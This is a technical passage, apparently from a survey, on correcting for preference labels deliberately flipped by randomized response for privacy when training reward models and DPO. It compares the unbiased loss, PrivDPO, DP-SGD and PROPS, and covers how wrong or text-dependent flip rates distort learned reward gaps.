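Lopsided pairs also make it harder to check a model with the unbiased loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan show that the variance flipping adds to the loss depends on the squared difference between the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse. For the log loss, that difference is the reward gap h, so the added variance is q(1 − q)h²/(1 − 2q)². At q = 0.25, the added standard deviation is 0.87 for a gap of 1 and 3.5 for a gap of 4. They note that the variance stays bounded if the model's outputs are bounded, but a few pairs with large gaps can still dominate the average loss on a small validation set.

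### Too few labels to correct

The large-sample formulas fail for rare kinds of comparison. For example, if all ten labels agree and q = 0.25, the implied clean preference is 150%, which is impossible, so both corrections push the gap towards infinity.

Ten unanimous clean labels also give an infinite gap under the ordinary log loss, but after flipping at q = 0.25, it takes only eight matching labels out of ten. If people are evenly split, the gap is infinite in either direction about 0.2% of the time with ten clean labels and about 11% of the time with ten flipped labels. If 95% of people prefer the same option, the corrected gap is infinite 45% of the time with ten flipped labels, about a third of the time with 100, and about 4% of the time with 1,000.

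Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyses this problem for classifiers that can memorize their training labels. Each image has one true class, and similar images appear in the data once or many times. Liu shows that the unbiased loss in effect trains the model on a corrected label. This label is Warner's estimate, capped at 0% or 100% when the formula gives a value outside that range. The correction exaggerates whatever majority the sample happens to contain.

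For example, suppose an image has three labels, each flipped with probability q = 0.25. There is a 16% chance that at least two are wrong. If exactly two are wrong, the true class has a raw share of 33%, which the correction lowers to 17% and label smoothing raises to 42%. If two of the three are right, the correction raises the true class's share from 67% to 83%, and smoothing lowers it to 58%.

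Liu therefore considers smoothing safer when labels are few, even though it shrinks the gaps further when labels are plentiful. Memorized false labels on common images do more total damage to accuracy than those on rare images, but corrections usually repair them. On rare images, corrections have a substantial chance of failing. People can genuinely disagree about preferences, so a misleading majority is more likely than in Liu's setting, where only flips cause disagreement.

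### Limits, priors and shared features

A developer can prevent infinite gaps by limiting their size or by using a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any labels about how large gaps usually are. The table compares a limit of 5 with a normal prior that has mean zero and standard deviation 2, both using the corrected likelihood at q = 0.25. During training, this prior adds a penalty of h²/8 once for each kind of pair.

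| Labels favouring the first response | Gap with no safeguard | Gap with a limit of 5 | Gap with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| 8 of 10 | Infinite | 5 | 1.63 |
| 10 of 10 | Infinite | 5 | 2.32 |
| 725 of 1,000 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.75 |

With this limit, a single extra label can still move the gap from 2.20 to 5. The reward model would therefore give its most extreme scores to some of the topics it has the least data on, and a language model trained on those scores would follow them.

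The prior causes the opposite error. It barely changes the gap for a preference with many labels but roughly halves it for a similar preference with only ten. The language model then learns only a weak version of what people want on rare topics. Flipping makes this worse because each label carries less information to counter the prior. For a 95% preference, matching the information in this prior takes about 5 labels without flipping or 88 with it.

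Xu and colleagues' method adds a penalty on squared scores, which they increase in their simulations as the average flip rate rises. The penalty affects all items alike there because each appears in about the same number of comparisons. In a dataset with common and rare topics, the same penalty would mainly shrink the scores for the rare ones.

The third remedy is to apply what the model learns from common topics to rare ones, as neural reward models do automatically. This solves most of the problem if people want the same things on both kinds of topic. For example, if the model learns from 100,000 comparisons about cooking and travel that people prefer accurate answers, it can apply that preference to a rare disease with ten comparisons.

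Borrowing does harm when the rare topic is an exception. Suppose people generally prefer detailed answers to short ones by a gap of 1, but prefer short ones by the same gap when the prompt is about a recent death. The model starts from the general preference and treats departures from it as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the labels arrive in their expected proportions, ten clean labels about bereavement reverse the estimated gap to 0.38 in favour of short answers. Ten labels flipped at q = 0.25 leave it at 0.27 in favour of detailed ones. The estimate changes sign at about 4 clean labels or 17 flipped ones. With fewer labels, the reward model favours detailed answers for bereaved people who want short ones, and this mistake barely lowers its accuracy across the whole dataset.

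### Evidence on rare groups

None of the studies cited here measures how flipped preference labels affect a reward model's treatment of rare topics or minority groups. The closest evidence comes from studies of classifiers.

The most relevant result is in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), which tested three training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. Calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) held up for the majority group while fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but even low error rates affected it for the minority group, which made up 30% of the data. These methods differ from the corrections for randomized response, and a topic with 0.1% of the labels could fare much worse than a group with 30%.

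*Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (2023) comes closer to randomized response in that its rare and common classes started with the same label error rate. It gave 20% of the images in a balanced dataset a wrong label before removing images from some classes. It then compared how subgroups of fewer than 50 images each influenced models trained with four losses, including label smoothing and a form of corrected likelihood, and found that their influence was uneven.

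Research on privacy also points to unequal effects. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) describes a model for judging the sentiment of tweets. Private training reduced its accuracy more for African-American users than for the majority group. That experiment didn't flip labels, but *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) analyses models trained on data altered by randomized response. It also cites several earlier findings that privacy methods affect majority and minority groups differently.

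Flipping labels at the same rate on every topic can still harm some topics more than others. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer on both a common topic with 5,001 labels and a rare one with 51. Flipping each label with probability q = 0.25 raises the chance that most labels on the rare topic favor the less popular kind of answer from 7% to 24%. On the common topic, that chance stays practically zero.

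The same applies to groups of annotators. If a group gives 400 of 20,000 labels, its preference on a question can be measured to within about 5 percentage points with clean labels and about 10 with flipped labels. A 58% preference would be distinguishable from an even split with clean labels but not with flipped ones. For the other 19,600 labels, the margin only grows from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

Collecting 1,600 flipped labels from the group would restore the original precision. But if the privacy budget covers everything a person contributes, those labels have to come from 1,600 different people, and a small group may not have that many.

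## Tests of corrected training on language models

In theory, correcting for the flips should restore the size of the reward gaps but have less effect on how responses are ranked. Results from tests on language models broadly fit this. Most of these tests use DPO instead of a separate reward model, and few distinguish the two effects. A corrected model may therefore score better because it ranks responses better, or only because it has moved further from its starting point.

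### Movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan ran the first test of the unbiased loss on a language model. The task was to continue a movie review so that it was positive. GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations for each opening, giving six pairs, and a sentiment classifier labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. The researchers took 10,000 pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability q = 0.4, and trained on the result. The table gives the average sentiment score of the trained models' reviews.

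| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, ordinary loss | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss fully restored DPO's score, even though 10,000 labels at this flip rate are only as informative as about 400 clean ones, so the task needs few labels. Uncorrected DPO's score also fluctuated during training, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600.

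The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.32 for uncorrected DPO, measured across reviews, not training runs. This is almost exactly the value we would get if 88% of the reviews scored near 1 and the rest near 0, so the uncorrected model apparently wrote one clearly negative review in eight.

The design of the test favours the unbiased loss. A classifier decided every label and near-ties had been removed, so the clean preferences were unanimous and the true reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is infinite for every pair. At q = 0.4, uncorrected training caps the gap for an isolated pair at 0.41. The score also ignores drift from the original model, so it doesn't penalise gaps that are too large. A smaller β would have let uncorrected DPO move further from the original model too, and might have reduced the difference between the methods.

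Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan also trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips, assuming that its labels already contain errors. A q of 0.1 worked best among values from 0.1 to 0.4. With Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 as the judge, the unbiased loss improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. This suggests that the loss can help on ordinary data, but it can't show recovery because nobody knows the true error rate.

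### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues reported a much larger test in August 2026, although they describe it as a test of PrivDPO, their proposed alternative to flipping labels. PrivDPO leaves the labels unchanged and multiplies the DPO loss for each example by a random number, which is sometimes negative.

Let g be the model's current reward gap in favour of the response that the person chose. Ordinary DPO pushes this gap up with strength s = 1 − σ(g). If the person had chosen the other response, the push in the same direction would have been s − 1. Everything else in the training step depends only on the prompt and the responses, which are public, so hiding the preference only requires randomizing this one number. PrivDPO replaces s with

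s + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
s − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

For example, with ε = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the push is 1.94 towards the chosen response about 62% of the time and 2.14 away from it otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 0.4.

Multiplying the loss has the same effect as changing each example's training step directly but takes far less memory. For a model with over 30 billion parameters, storing the training step for a single example takes more than 100 GB.

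### The same steps as flipped labels with the unbiased loss

The unbiased loss removes the bias that randomized response introduces into DPO, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' argument that simple processing of the flipped labels can't remove it. Over one pass through the data, this loss gives exactly the same random training steps as PrivDPO.

To prove this, substitute q = 1/(e^ε + 1). Then

1 − q = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and q/(1 − 2q) = 1/(e^ε − 1).

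With probability 1 − q, randomized response keeps the label. The unbiased loss then pushes towards the chosen response with strength

1 − σ(g) + q/(1 − 2q) = s + 1/(e^ε − 1),

which is PrivDPO's first outcome, with the same probability.

With probability q, randomized response reverses the label. The gap in favour of the recorded response is now −g, so the unbiased loss pushes towards that response with strength

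1 − σ(−g) + q/(1 − 2q) = 1 − s + 1/(e^ε − 1).

This push points away from the response the person chose. Changing its sign gives s − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), which is PrivDPO's second outcome, again with the same probability. ∎

PrivDPO amounts to randomized response followed by the robust DPO loss from 2024. Jiang and colleagues did not use that combination as a baseline. They compared PrivDPO with randomized response followed by ordinary DPO, so the difference between the two rows in their tables measures what the correction adds.

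### What the correction adds

They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, making one pass over the data in each run. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, and the margin is the average reward gap in favour of the preferred response.

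| Training | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Margin, ε = 0.5 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Margin, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, uncorrected | 58.6% | 0.040 | 60.3% | 0.109 |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 0.154 | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| Clean labels | 64.8% | 0.393 | 64.8% | 0.393 |

At ε = 0.5, the correction nearly quadrupled the margin but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Jiang and colleagues ran each setting with a single random seed, and accuracy varied by about one point between seeds in preliminary runs, so this gain could easily be chance. But the correction raised accuracy in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and budget, by an average of 2.1 points at ε = 0.5 and 1.4 at ε = 1. Without the correction, accuracy at those budgets was on average 5.6 and 2.6 points lower than with clean labels.

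According to the shrinkage formula, ignoring the flips multiplies small gaps by 1 − 2q, which is 0.24 at ε = 0.5. Dividing the uncorrected margin by the PrivDPO margin for each of the nine combinations gives ratios between 0.22 and 0.28, with an average of 0.24. At ε = 1 the formula gives 0.46 and the measured average is 0.40. The measured average is expected to be lower, because larger gaps shrink by more than small ones. The formula fits these models much better than it fitted Wu's reward models.

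The agreement could also come from the start of training. When all gaps are zero, the gradient of the unbiased loss is exactly 1/(1 − 2q) times that of the ordinary loss, so a short training run could produce the same ratio of margins even if neither model was close to its end point. This probably explains little here, because the training algorithm, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

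Even with the correction, the margins averaged only 57% of the clean-label margin at ε = 0.5 and 76% at ε = 1. Noise accounts for some of the shortfall, but the clean-label model was also fine-tuned differently before DPO. Developers usually fine-tune a language model on the preferred responses at this stage, which would reveal the clean labels, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the private models equally on both responses in each pair. Anyone who flips labels for privacy has to fine-tune either on both responses or on the ones that the flipped labels favour.

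Two more methods in the paper show that removing bias isn't enough if doing so adds too much noise. Both give the right training step on average, but they are designed to protect any number in a range, although a preference can produce only two values. At ε = 0.5, the method named after John Duchi replaces s with about 4.1 or −4.1, so its variance is roughly four times PrivDPO's. Its margin was larger than that of uncorrected flipping in all 18 combinations, but its accuracy was lower in 11 of them.

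The results for larger models are harder to explain. The table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF at ε = 0.5 for four Qwen2.5 models.

| Parameters | Flipped labels, uncorrected | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

Correcting for the flips produced a gain of nearly 10 points at 32 billion parameters, far more than expected from the results for smaller models. Ignoring the flips mainly shrinks the gaps between reward scores, and there is no obvious reason why it should do more harm to their order in a larger model. Jiang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size, so the uncorrected 32-billion-parameter model may have trained badly. More seeds and some tuning would show whether it did.

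### Better order or a harder push?

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' responses at ε = 0.5. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, PrivDPO beat uncorrected flipping in 65% of comparisons and clean-label DPO in 47%. A lead of 65 to 35 seems large for two points of accuracy, probably because a model that learns very small gaps hardly moves from where it started. Jiang and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout. Lowering it to about 0.024 for the uncorrected model would have offset most of the shrinkage in small gaps, so a developer who tunes β would probably benefit less from the correction.

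Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, and the unbiased loss still performed much better than ordinary DPO. The table gives win rates against the starting model, averaged over two datasets.

| Model and loss | No flips | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary DPO | 78.8% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unbiased loss | 87.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, ordinary DPO | 74.7% | 66.8% | 56.4% |
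| Qwen-3-1.7B, unbiased loss | 81.6% | 72.7% | 69.2% |

The unbiased loss is identical to the ordinary loss when it assumes a flip rate of zero, yet in the column without deliberate flips (q = 0) its win rate was 7 or 8 points higher. The tuned loss must therefore have assumed a flip rate above zero, which either corrected errors already in the data or trained the model more aggressively. Subtracting this difference from the gains at q = 0.4 leaves about 10 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen that come from better handling of the deliberate flips.

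These gains are much larger than the 0.2 and 2.0 points that the same paper found for separate reward models. The difference would make sense if much of the benefit in DPO comes from restoring the strength of the training signal, since the reinforcement learning that follows a reward model has its own setting for how far the language model can drift from its starting point. Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to labels that are implausible under the model and doesn't require the flip rate, did slightly better on average than the unbiased loss with both language models.

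### Reusing flipped labels

PrivDPO draws its random numbers during training, so the developer needs the clean labels until training ends. It guarantees privacy against outsiders who see the trained model or its intermediate versions. Corrected randomized response allows the annotator's own device to randomize the labels, so the same training steps can run without anyone collecting the clean ones.

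PrivDPO and label flipping also differ when training makes more than one pass over the data. PrivDPO draws a new random number each time it uses a label, so the privacy loss adds up. With label flipping, the privacy loss for each label stays at ε however often the developer uses it. Jiang and colleagues trained for a single pass, as is common with DPO, so their experiments did not incur the extra loss.

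If a developer with a total privacy budget of ε = 1 randomizes the labels afresh in each of three training passes, each pass gets a third of the budget, which means a flip rate of 0.417. The three draws for one label together carry about as much information as 0.08 clean labels. Randomizing the label once at ε = 1 gives as much information as 0.21 clean labels, and all three passes can reuse the result. When the budget is small, splitting it over k passes reduces the information by a factor of about k.

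A developer who tries five values of β with PrivDPO and wants to release or compare all five models uses five times the privacy budget of a single run. With flipped labels, all five runs together use no more of the budget than one. The developer can also use the same labels to train a separate reward model or try a loss invented later. PrivDPO depends on the exact form of the DPO loss, and Jiang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't apply directly to DPO's variants.

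One advantage of fresh random flips is that a network can't memorize them. If the flips are fixed, training for several passes with the unbiased loss calls for early stopping or a similar precaution.

Memorization was slight after a single training pass. Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who guesses each person's choice from the model's rewards, and measured how much more the guesses improved on training pairs than on test pairs. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 9.8 percentage points. At ε = 0.5, the advantage was 0.2 points with uncorrected flipping and practically zero with PrivDPO. The correction therefore revealed no more than flipping alone, as the theory guarantees. However, the attack was simple, and at this privacy budget the guarantee would allow accuracy on evenly split pairs to rise by up to 12 points, from 50% to 62%.

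### Adding noise to the gradients instead

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. It computes the gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the training step, and shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. It then combines the gradients and adds random noise in every parameter. This protects the prompt and responses as well as the label, but it requires a trusted party and a lot of noise.

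In the test by Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD learned almost nothing. It reached an accuracy of 55% and a margin of 0.01 with Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF at ε = 16, a very weak privacy guarantee. Uncorrected flipping did better at ε = 0.5, a much stronger one. Changing the maximum gradient length didn't help DP-SGD, which also took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) got much better results from DP-SGD. They used it to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, first on preferred responses and then with DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses 36.3% of the time at ε = 1 and 38.7% without privacy, averaged over five seeds. The DPO stage added 5.2 points with privacy and 6.7 without, so most of the gain from preference training remained despite the noise.

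The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues used one rate in all their experiments and did not tune it. Qi and colleagues, who compared privacy methods on survey data, raised it fifty-fold for DP-SGD because the shortened gradients and the noise would otherwise suppress learning. Gao and Yang did not test flipped labels, so how corrected flipping compares with well-tuned DP-SGD is still unknown. The comparison matters mainly to developers who have a trusted party and need to protect only the labels.

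### Letting a partly trained model judge

In *PROPS*, Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from flipped labels by using the model to help with the labelling. They flip all the labels, train a first model with ordinary DPO on half of them, and use this model to choose the better response in each pair of the other half. They then combine the model's choice with the flipped label to make a new label for each of these pairs, and continue training on the new labels. They don't use the clean labels after the flipping, so the guarantee stays at ε.

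To combine the votes, PROPS needs to know how often the model is wrong. It estimates this from how often the two votes disagree:

model's error rate = (share of disagreements − q) / (1 − 2q).

This is Warner's formula again. It assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the flips, which is reasonable because the model never saw the flips in the second half. The estimate can be very imprecise when ε is small. With 1,000 pairs at ε = 0.1, its standard error is about 32 percentage points. However, Teku and colleagues found that it came close to the true error rate in their experiments.

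PROPS then weights each vote by the log-odds that it is right and picks the label with the larger total. Since there are only two votes, the one with the larger weight always decides the label. If the model's estimated error rate is below the flip rate q, PROPS uses the model's label for every pair and discards the flipped labels. Otherwise, it keeps the flipped labels unchanged. The method therefore never combines the two sources, and its error bound depends on the smaller of the two error rates.

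At ε = 1, the model's judgments replace the labels only if it is right more than 73% of the time. The implicit rewards in the tests by Jiang and colleagues didn't reach this level on any dataset, even with clean labels. At ε = 0.1, the model only has to be right more than 52.5% of the time. This lower threshold fits the paper's emphasis on strict privacy, but when the model passes it, the second half of training trains the model on its own judgments. If the first model has learned to favour long answers, the second half reinforces that preference. The theory treats the model's mistakes as random flips, but mistakes caused by a consistent preference for length don't average out as random flips do.

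The corrected likelihood makes better use of the same idea, because it weighs the label against the model's own judgment separately for each pair.

Teku and colleagues compared PROPS with uncorrected flipping on three models of up to 1 billion parameters and two datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. PROPS won or tied 46% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the setting. Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. If 10% of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 55%, a level PROPS exceeded in 14 of 18 cases. Its results showed no consistent pattern across privacy budgets, and adding a third stage made them worse at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. The paper doesn't compare PROPS with the unbiased loss, which uses all the labels and needs only one stage.

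### Survey answers

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues compared flipping with DP-SGD on a different kind of preference: answers to the World Values Survey, on scales such as "very often" to "not at all often". For each of 94 questions, they took the median answer, rewrote the question 20 times, and trained language models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to predict the answer. Randomized response had a probability, set by ε, of replacing each label with another option chosen at random. Qi and colleagues did not correct for these replacements.

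Randomized response did best. With the larger model, its lowest average error was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for DP-SGD and 0.092 for training without privacy. But it reached 0.089 at ε = 16, where, with four possible answers, the chance that it changes even one of the 1,500 training labels is about 1 in 2,000. The best private model therefore almost certainly trained on unchanged labels, and its lead over training without privacy must come from chance. This is unsurprising given single runs and a test set built from only 19 different questions.

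The rewriting also weakens the privacy guarantee. Qi and colleagues randomize each of the 1,500 records separately, but the 20 versions of a question share one original answer. At ε = 2 with four options, someone who sees all 20 labels can almost always recover that answer by taking the most common one. The privacy budget for the original answer is 40 instead of 2. Randomizing each answer once and copying the result to all 20 versions would have kept the budget at 2.

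Their second experiment, which is more informative, measured how closely a model's answers to survey questions matched the distribution of human answers from different countries. The similarity was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. Randomized response reached 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, ahead of DP-SGD. It therefore kept about 40% of the improvement at a fairly strict privacy budget and nearly all of it at a loose one.

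### Newer tests and use in practice

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), also from October, is closer to deliberate flipping because it gives the unbiased loss and label smoothing the true flip rate. Both are baselines for a new method that weights each label by its estimated reliability. The paper trains Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs at flip rates up to 30%, with three seeds each. Models trained with the new method beat those trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels in 53.4% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, 53.7% at 20% and 55.1% at 30%. More flips can't make labels more informative, so the slight rise is probably chance. The lead over clean-label DPO suggests that the weighting helps in some way besides undoing flips.

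Randomized response, which Cho and Sun call a standard way to make preference labels private, is so far standard mainly in research. All the experiments above simulate the flips on existing datasets whose clean labels the researchers already had. Jiang and colleagues describe PrivDPO as a practical step toward deployment. None of these papers reports a commercial language model trained on deliberately flipped labels.

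## When the flips differ from what the correction assumes

The unbiased loss and the corrected likelihood both assume that the developer uses the right flip rate, that the flips are independent of the text, and that nobody tampers with the labels. Randomized response meets the first two conditions by design, but it can't prevent tampering. Human mistakes usually violate the first two.

### A wrong flip rate

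Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2 and 90% of people prefer the first response. After flipping, 74% of the labels favour it. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.1 estimates the original preference as (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8, or 80%. Assuming 0.3 gives (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4, or 110%, which no reward gap can produce.

If the true flip rate is q and the developer assumes q̂, the corrected preference lies (1 − 2q)/(1 − 2q̂) times as far from 50% as the clean one. The table shows the learned gap for three preferences when the true rate is 0.2.

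| Assumed rate | 60% preference (true gap 0.41) | 90% preference (true gap 2.20) | 99% preference (true gap 4.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 | Infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | Infinite | Infinite |

With the unbiased loss, assuming a flip rate q̂ below the true rate q has the same average effect as making no correction for flips at the lower rate (q − q̂)/(1 − 2q̂). This rate is 0.125 when the true rate is 0.2 and the assumed rate is 0.1. The problems of uncorrected training therefore remain, in a milder form, including the ceiling on single gaps, which is 1.95 in this case. Rankings can also still reverse. In the four-response example with three comparisons and a true rate of 0.1, even assuming a rate of 0.0997 puts B ahead of A.

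Assuming too high a flip rate distorts lopsided pairs the most. A pair's reward gap becomes infinite once the assumed rate reaches the share of contrary labels in the flipped data, which is 26% for the 90% preference and only 20.6% for the 99% preference. Early stopping or a limit on rewards would keep the gap finite, but its size would then depend more on the safeguard than on the labels. The corrected likelihood's loss stays bounded, but it is also still minimized by an infinite gap.

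Neither mistake changes which response in a pair gets the higher reward when the model fits that pair separately from the others, because (1 − 2q)/(1 − 2q̂) is positive as long as both rates are below one half. The ranking of all responses also stays the same if annotators compare all pairs equally often, each response has its own reward, and a finite fit exists.

### Known rates and estimated ones

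A developer who deliberately flips labels sets q from the privacy budget, so they don't need to estimate it. The share of labels actually flipped will differ slightly from q because of sampling error, typically by about 0.4 percentage points in 10,000 labels at q = 0.25. This error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Software mistakes are a more realistic worry. Accidentally running a flip at q = 0.2 twice gives a rate of 0.32. The developer can check for this by passing labels with known values through the randomizing step. A thousand test labels are enough to measure a rate of 0.2 to within about 2.5 percentage points. Another possible mistake is using the wrong loss in TRL, a widely used training library. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, ran the unbiased loss in TRL by choosing the "robust" loss type and entering the flip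 rate under a setting called label_smoothing. Entering the rate without changing the loss type would apply actual label smoothing, which shrinks the gaps further.

When nobody introduced the errors on purpose, there is no recorded flip rate to look up, and the labels for a single pair aren't enough to determine it. If 74% of the labels favor one response, the clean preference could be 90% with a flip rate of 0.2, 80% with a flip rate of 0.1, or 74% with no flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan propose choosing the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. If performance is measured by win rate, the chosen value may not be the true rate, because a higher assumed rate also widens every gap, much as a lower β would, and some models improve for that reason alone.

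Zhou and colleagues report that when they added random flips to clean labels at a rate of about 0.27 and trained with the unbiased loss, the model did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on the untouched labels. They suggest the added noise helps the way label smoothing does. But their dataset had only 1,697 pairs, and win rates in the same set of experiments varied by up to 5.6 points between seeds, so the improvement may be due to chance.

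Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in the same dataset can differ widely. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan got their best results on HH-RLHF by assuming a flip rate of 0.1, and Wu puts its share of wrong labels at perhaps 10% to 15%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labelling errors, and estimated 39.0% for HH-RLHF, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and 3.6% for HelpSteer.

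The 39.0% is a share of 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, so the program seems to have judged each response separately. The figure is therefore probably not a flip rate. When responses are judged separately, correct labels can look inconsistent, because a mediocre response can rightly win against a bad one while a similar response rightly loses to a good one. If the true flip rate were 0.1 and a developer entered 0.39, every pair with a clean preference above about 64% would get an infinite reward gap.

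### Different rates for different labels

Annotators may want different levels of privacy, in which case each label has its own known flip rate, q. The unbiased loss still works if the developer uses each label's own q in the formula, because every label's loss then has the right average, and so does the total.

Some labels are much noisier than others, and treating them all equally wastes information. Suppose 10,000 labels on evenly split pairs have a budget of ε = 3 and another 10,000 have ε = 0.5. The first group is worth about 8,200 clean labels. Adding the second group with equal weight lowers the total to about 2,200, while weighting each label by (1 − 2q)² raises it to about 8,800. The corrected likelihood already applies almost exactly these weights to close pairs.

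A developer who knows only the average flip rate can still remove the bias if every kind of pair has the same mix of flip rates. If the mix varies, the correction is too weak for some pairs and too strong for others. Suppose the ε = 3 annotators label one topic and the ε = 0.5 annotators label another, and both are corrected at their average rate. Preferences on the second topic then end up 43% as far from one half as they should be, while on the first topic any clean preference above about 82% gets an infinite reward gap.

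### Human error beneath the flips

Suppose an annotator accidentally picks the response they like less with probability η, and the randomizing step then flips the label with probability q. Two reversals cancel out, so the final label is wrong with probability η + q − 2ηq. The remaining signal is easier to calculate, because the two factors multiply:

(1 − 2η)(1 − 2q).

With η = 0.1 and q = 0.25, the signal is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which corresponds to a total error rate of 0.3. Correcting for q alone divides the signal by 1 − 2q and leaves 1 − 2η. The reward model then learns the intended ordering, which is what people said, mistakes included. The developer doesn't need to know η to make this correction.

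The main reason to correct for η too is that a constant rate of mistakes limits reward gaps just as deliberate flips do. Without the correction, even a unanimous preference looks like a gap of only 2.2 at η = 0.1. Christiano and colleagues built an assumed error rate into their reward model for this reason. The correction matters most for responses that almost everybody would reject, such as dangerous ones.

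Mistakes look just like real disagreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 66% of pairs. This could happen if everyone had the same preferences and made mistakes 22% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes and every pair split people 78 to 22. In the second case, correcting for a 22% error rate would turn these 78% majorities into unanimous preferences with infinite reward gaps.

Asking the same people to label some pairs twice gives better evidence. If they contradict themselves 18% of the time and their mistakes are independent, η is about 0.1. Repeated labels don't reveal stable biases, such as always favouring longer answers, and each repeat uses more of the privacy budget. Mistakes are also probably more common on some prompts than on others. It therefore makes sense to always correct for q, but to correct for η only when there is separate evidence about it. A low estimate of η is then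 safer than a high one, because undercorrected gaps stay finite.

A developer who corrects for both mistakes and deliberate flips shouldn't add their rates, because a flip reverses a mistake on the same label. In the example, adding the mistake rate of 0.1 to the flip rate of 0.25 gives 0.35 instead of the correct 0.3, and every true preference above 87.5% then gets an infinite reward gap. Correcting for both also takes more labels. On evenly split pairs, it takes 6.25 labels to match one label without mistakes or flips, compared with 4 if there are only flips.

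### Flips that depend on the text

*Learning Where It Matters* compares random flips with flips chosen by response length to make shorter responses appear better. Its method, GAPO, reduces the influence of labels it rates as fragile. The table gives the share of HH-RLHF test pairs that Pythia-2.8B ordered correctly after training with GAPO, ordinary DPO or Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to implausible labels.

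| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length | GAPO, random flips | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
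| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels by length lowered DPO's score by 11.6 points, almost twice the drop from flipping 40% at random. The slight recovery at 20% suggests that these figures vary by a few points from run to run, but a drop of 11.6 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

Flips that all go in one direction do much more damage than random flips. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs. Flipping 10% of all labels at random lowers this share to 54%. If the same number of flips all hit labels that favour the longer answer, the share falls to 45%, so most labels now favour the shorter answer.

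Correcting at a single rate can't fix this, because it moves preferences further from 50% without changing their direction. The unbiased loss at q = 0.1 would turn the 45% into 44%, making the error slightly worse. Symmetric losses, which also assume the flips are independent of the text, wouldn't restore the direction either.

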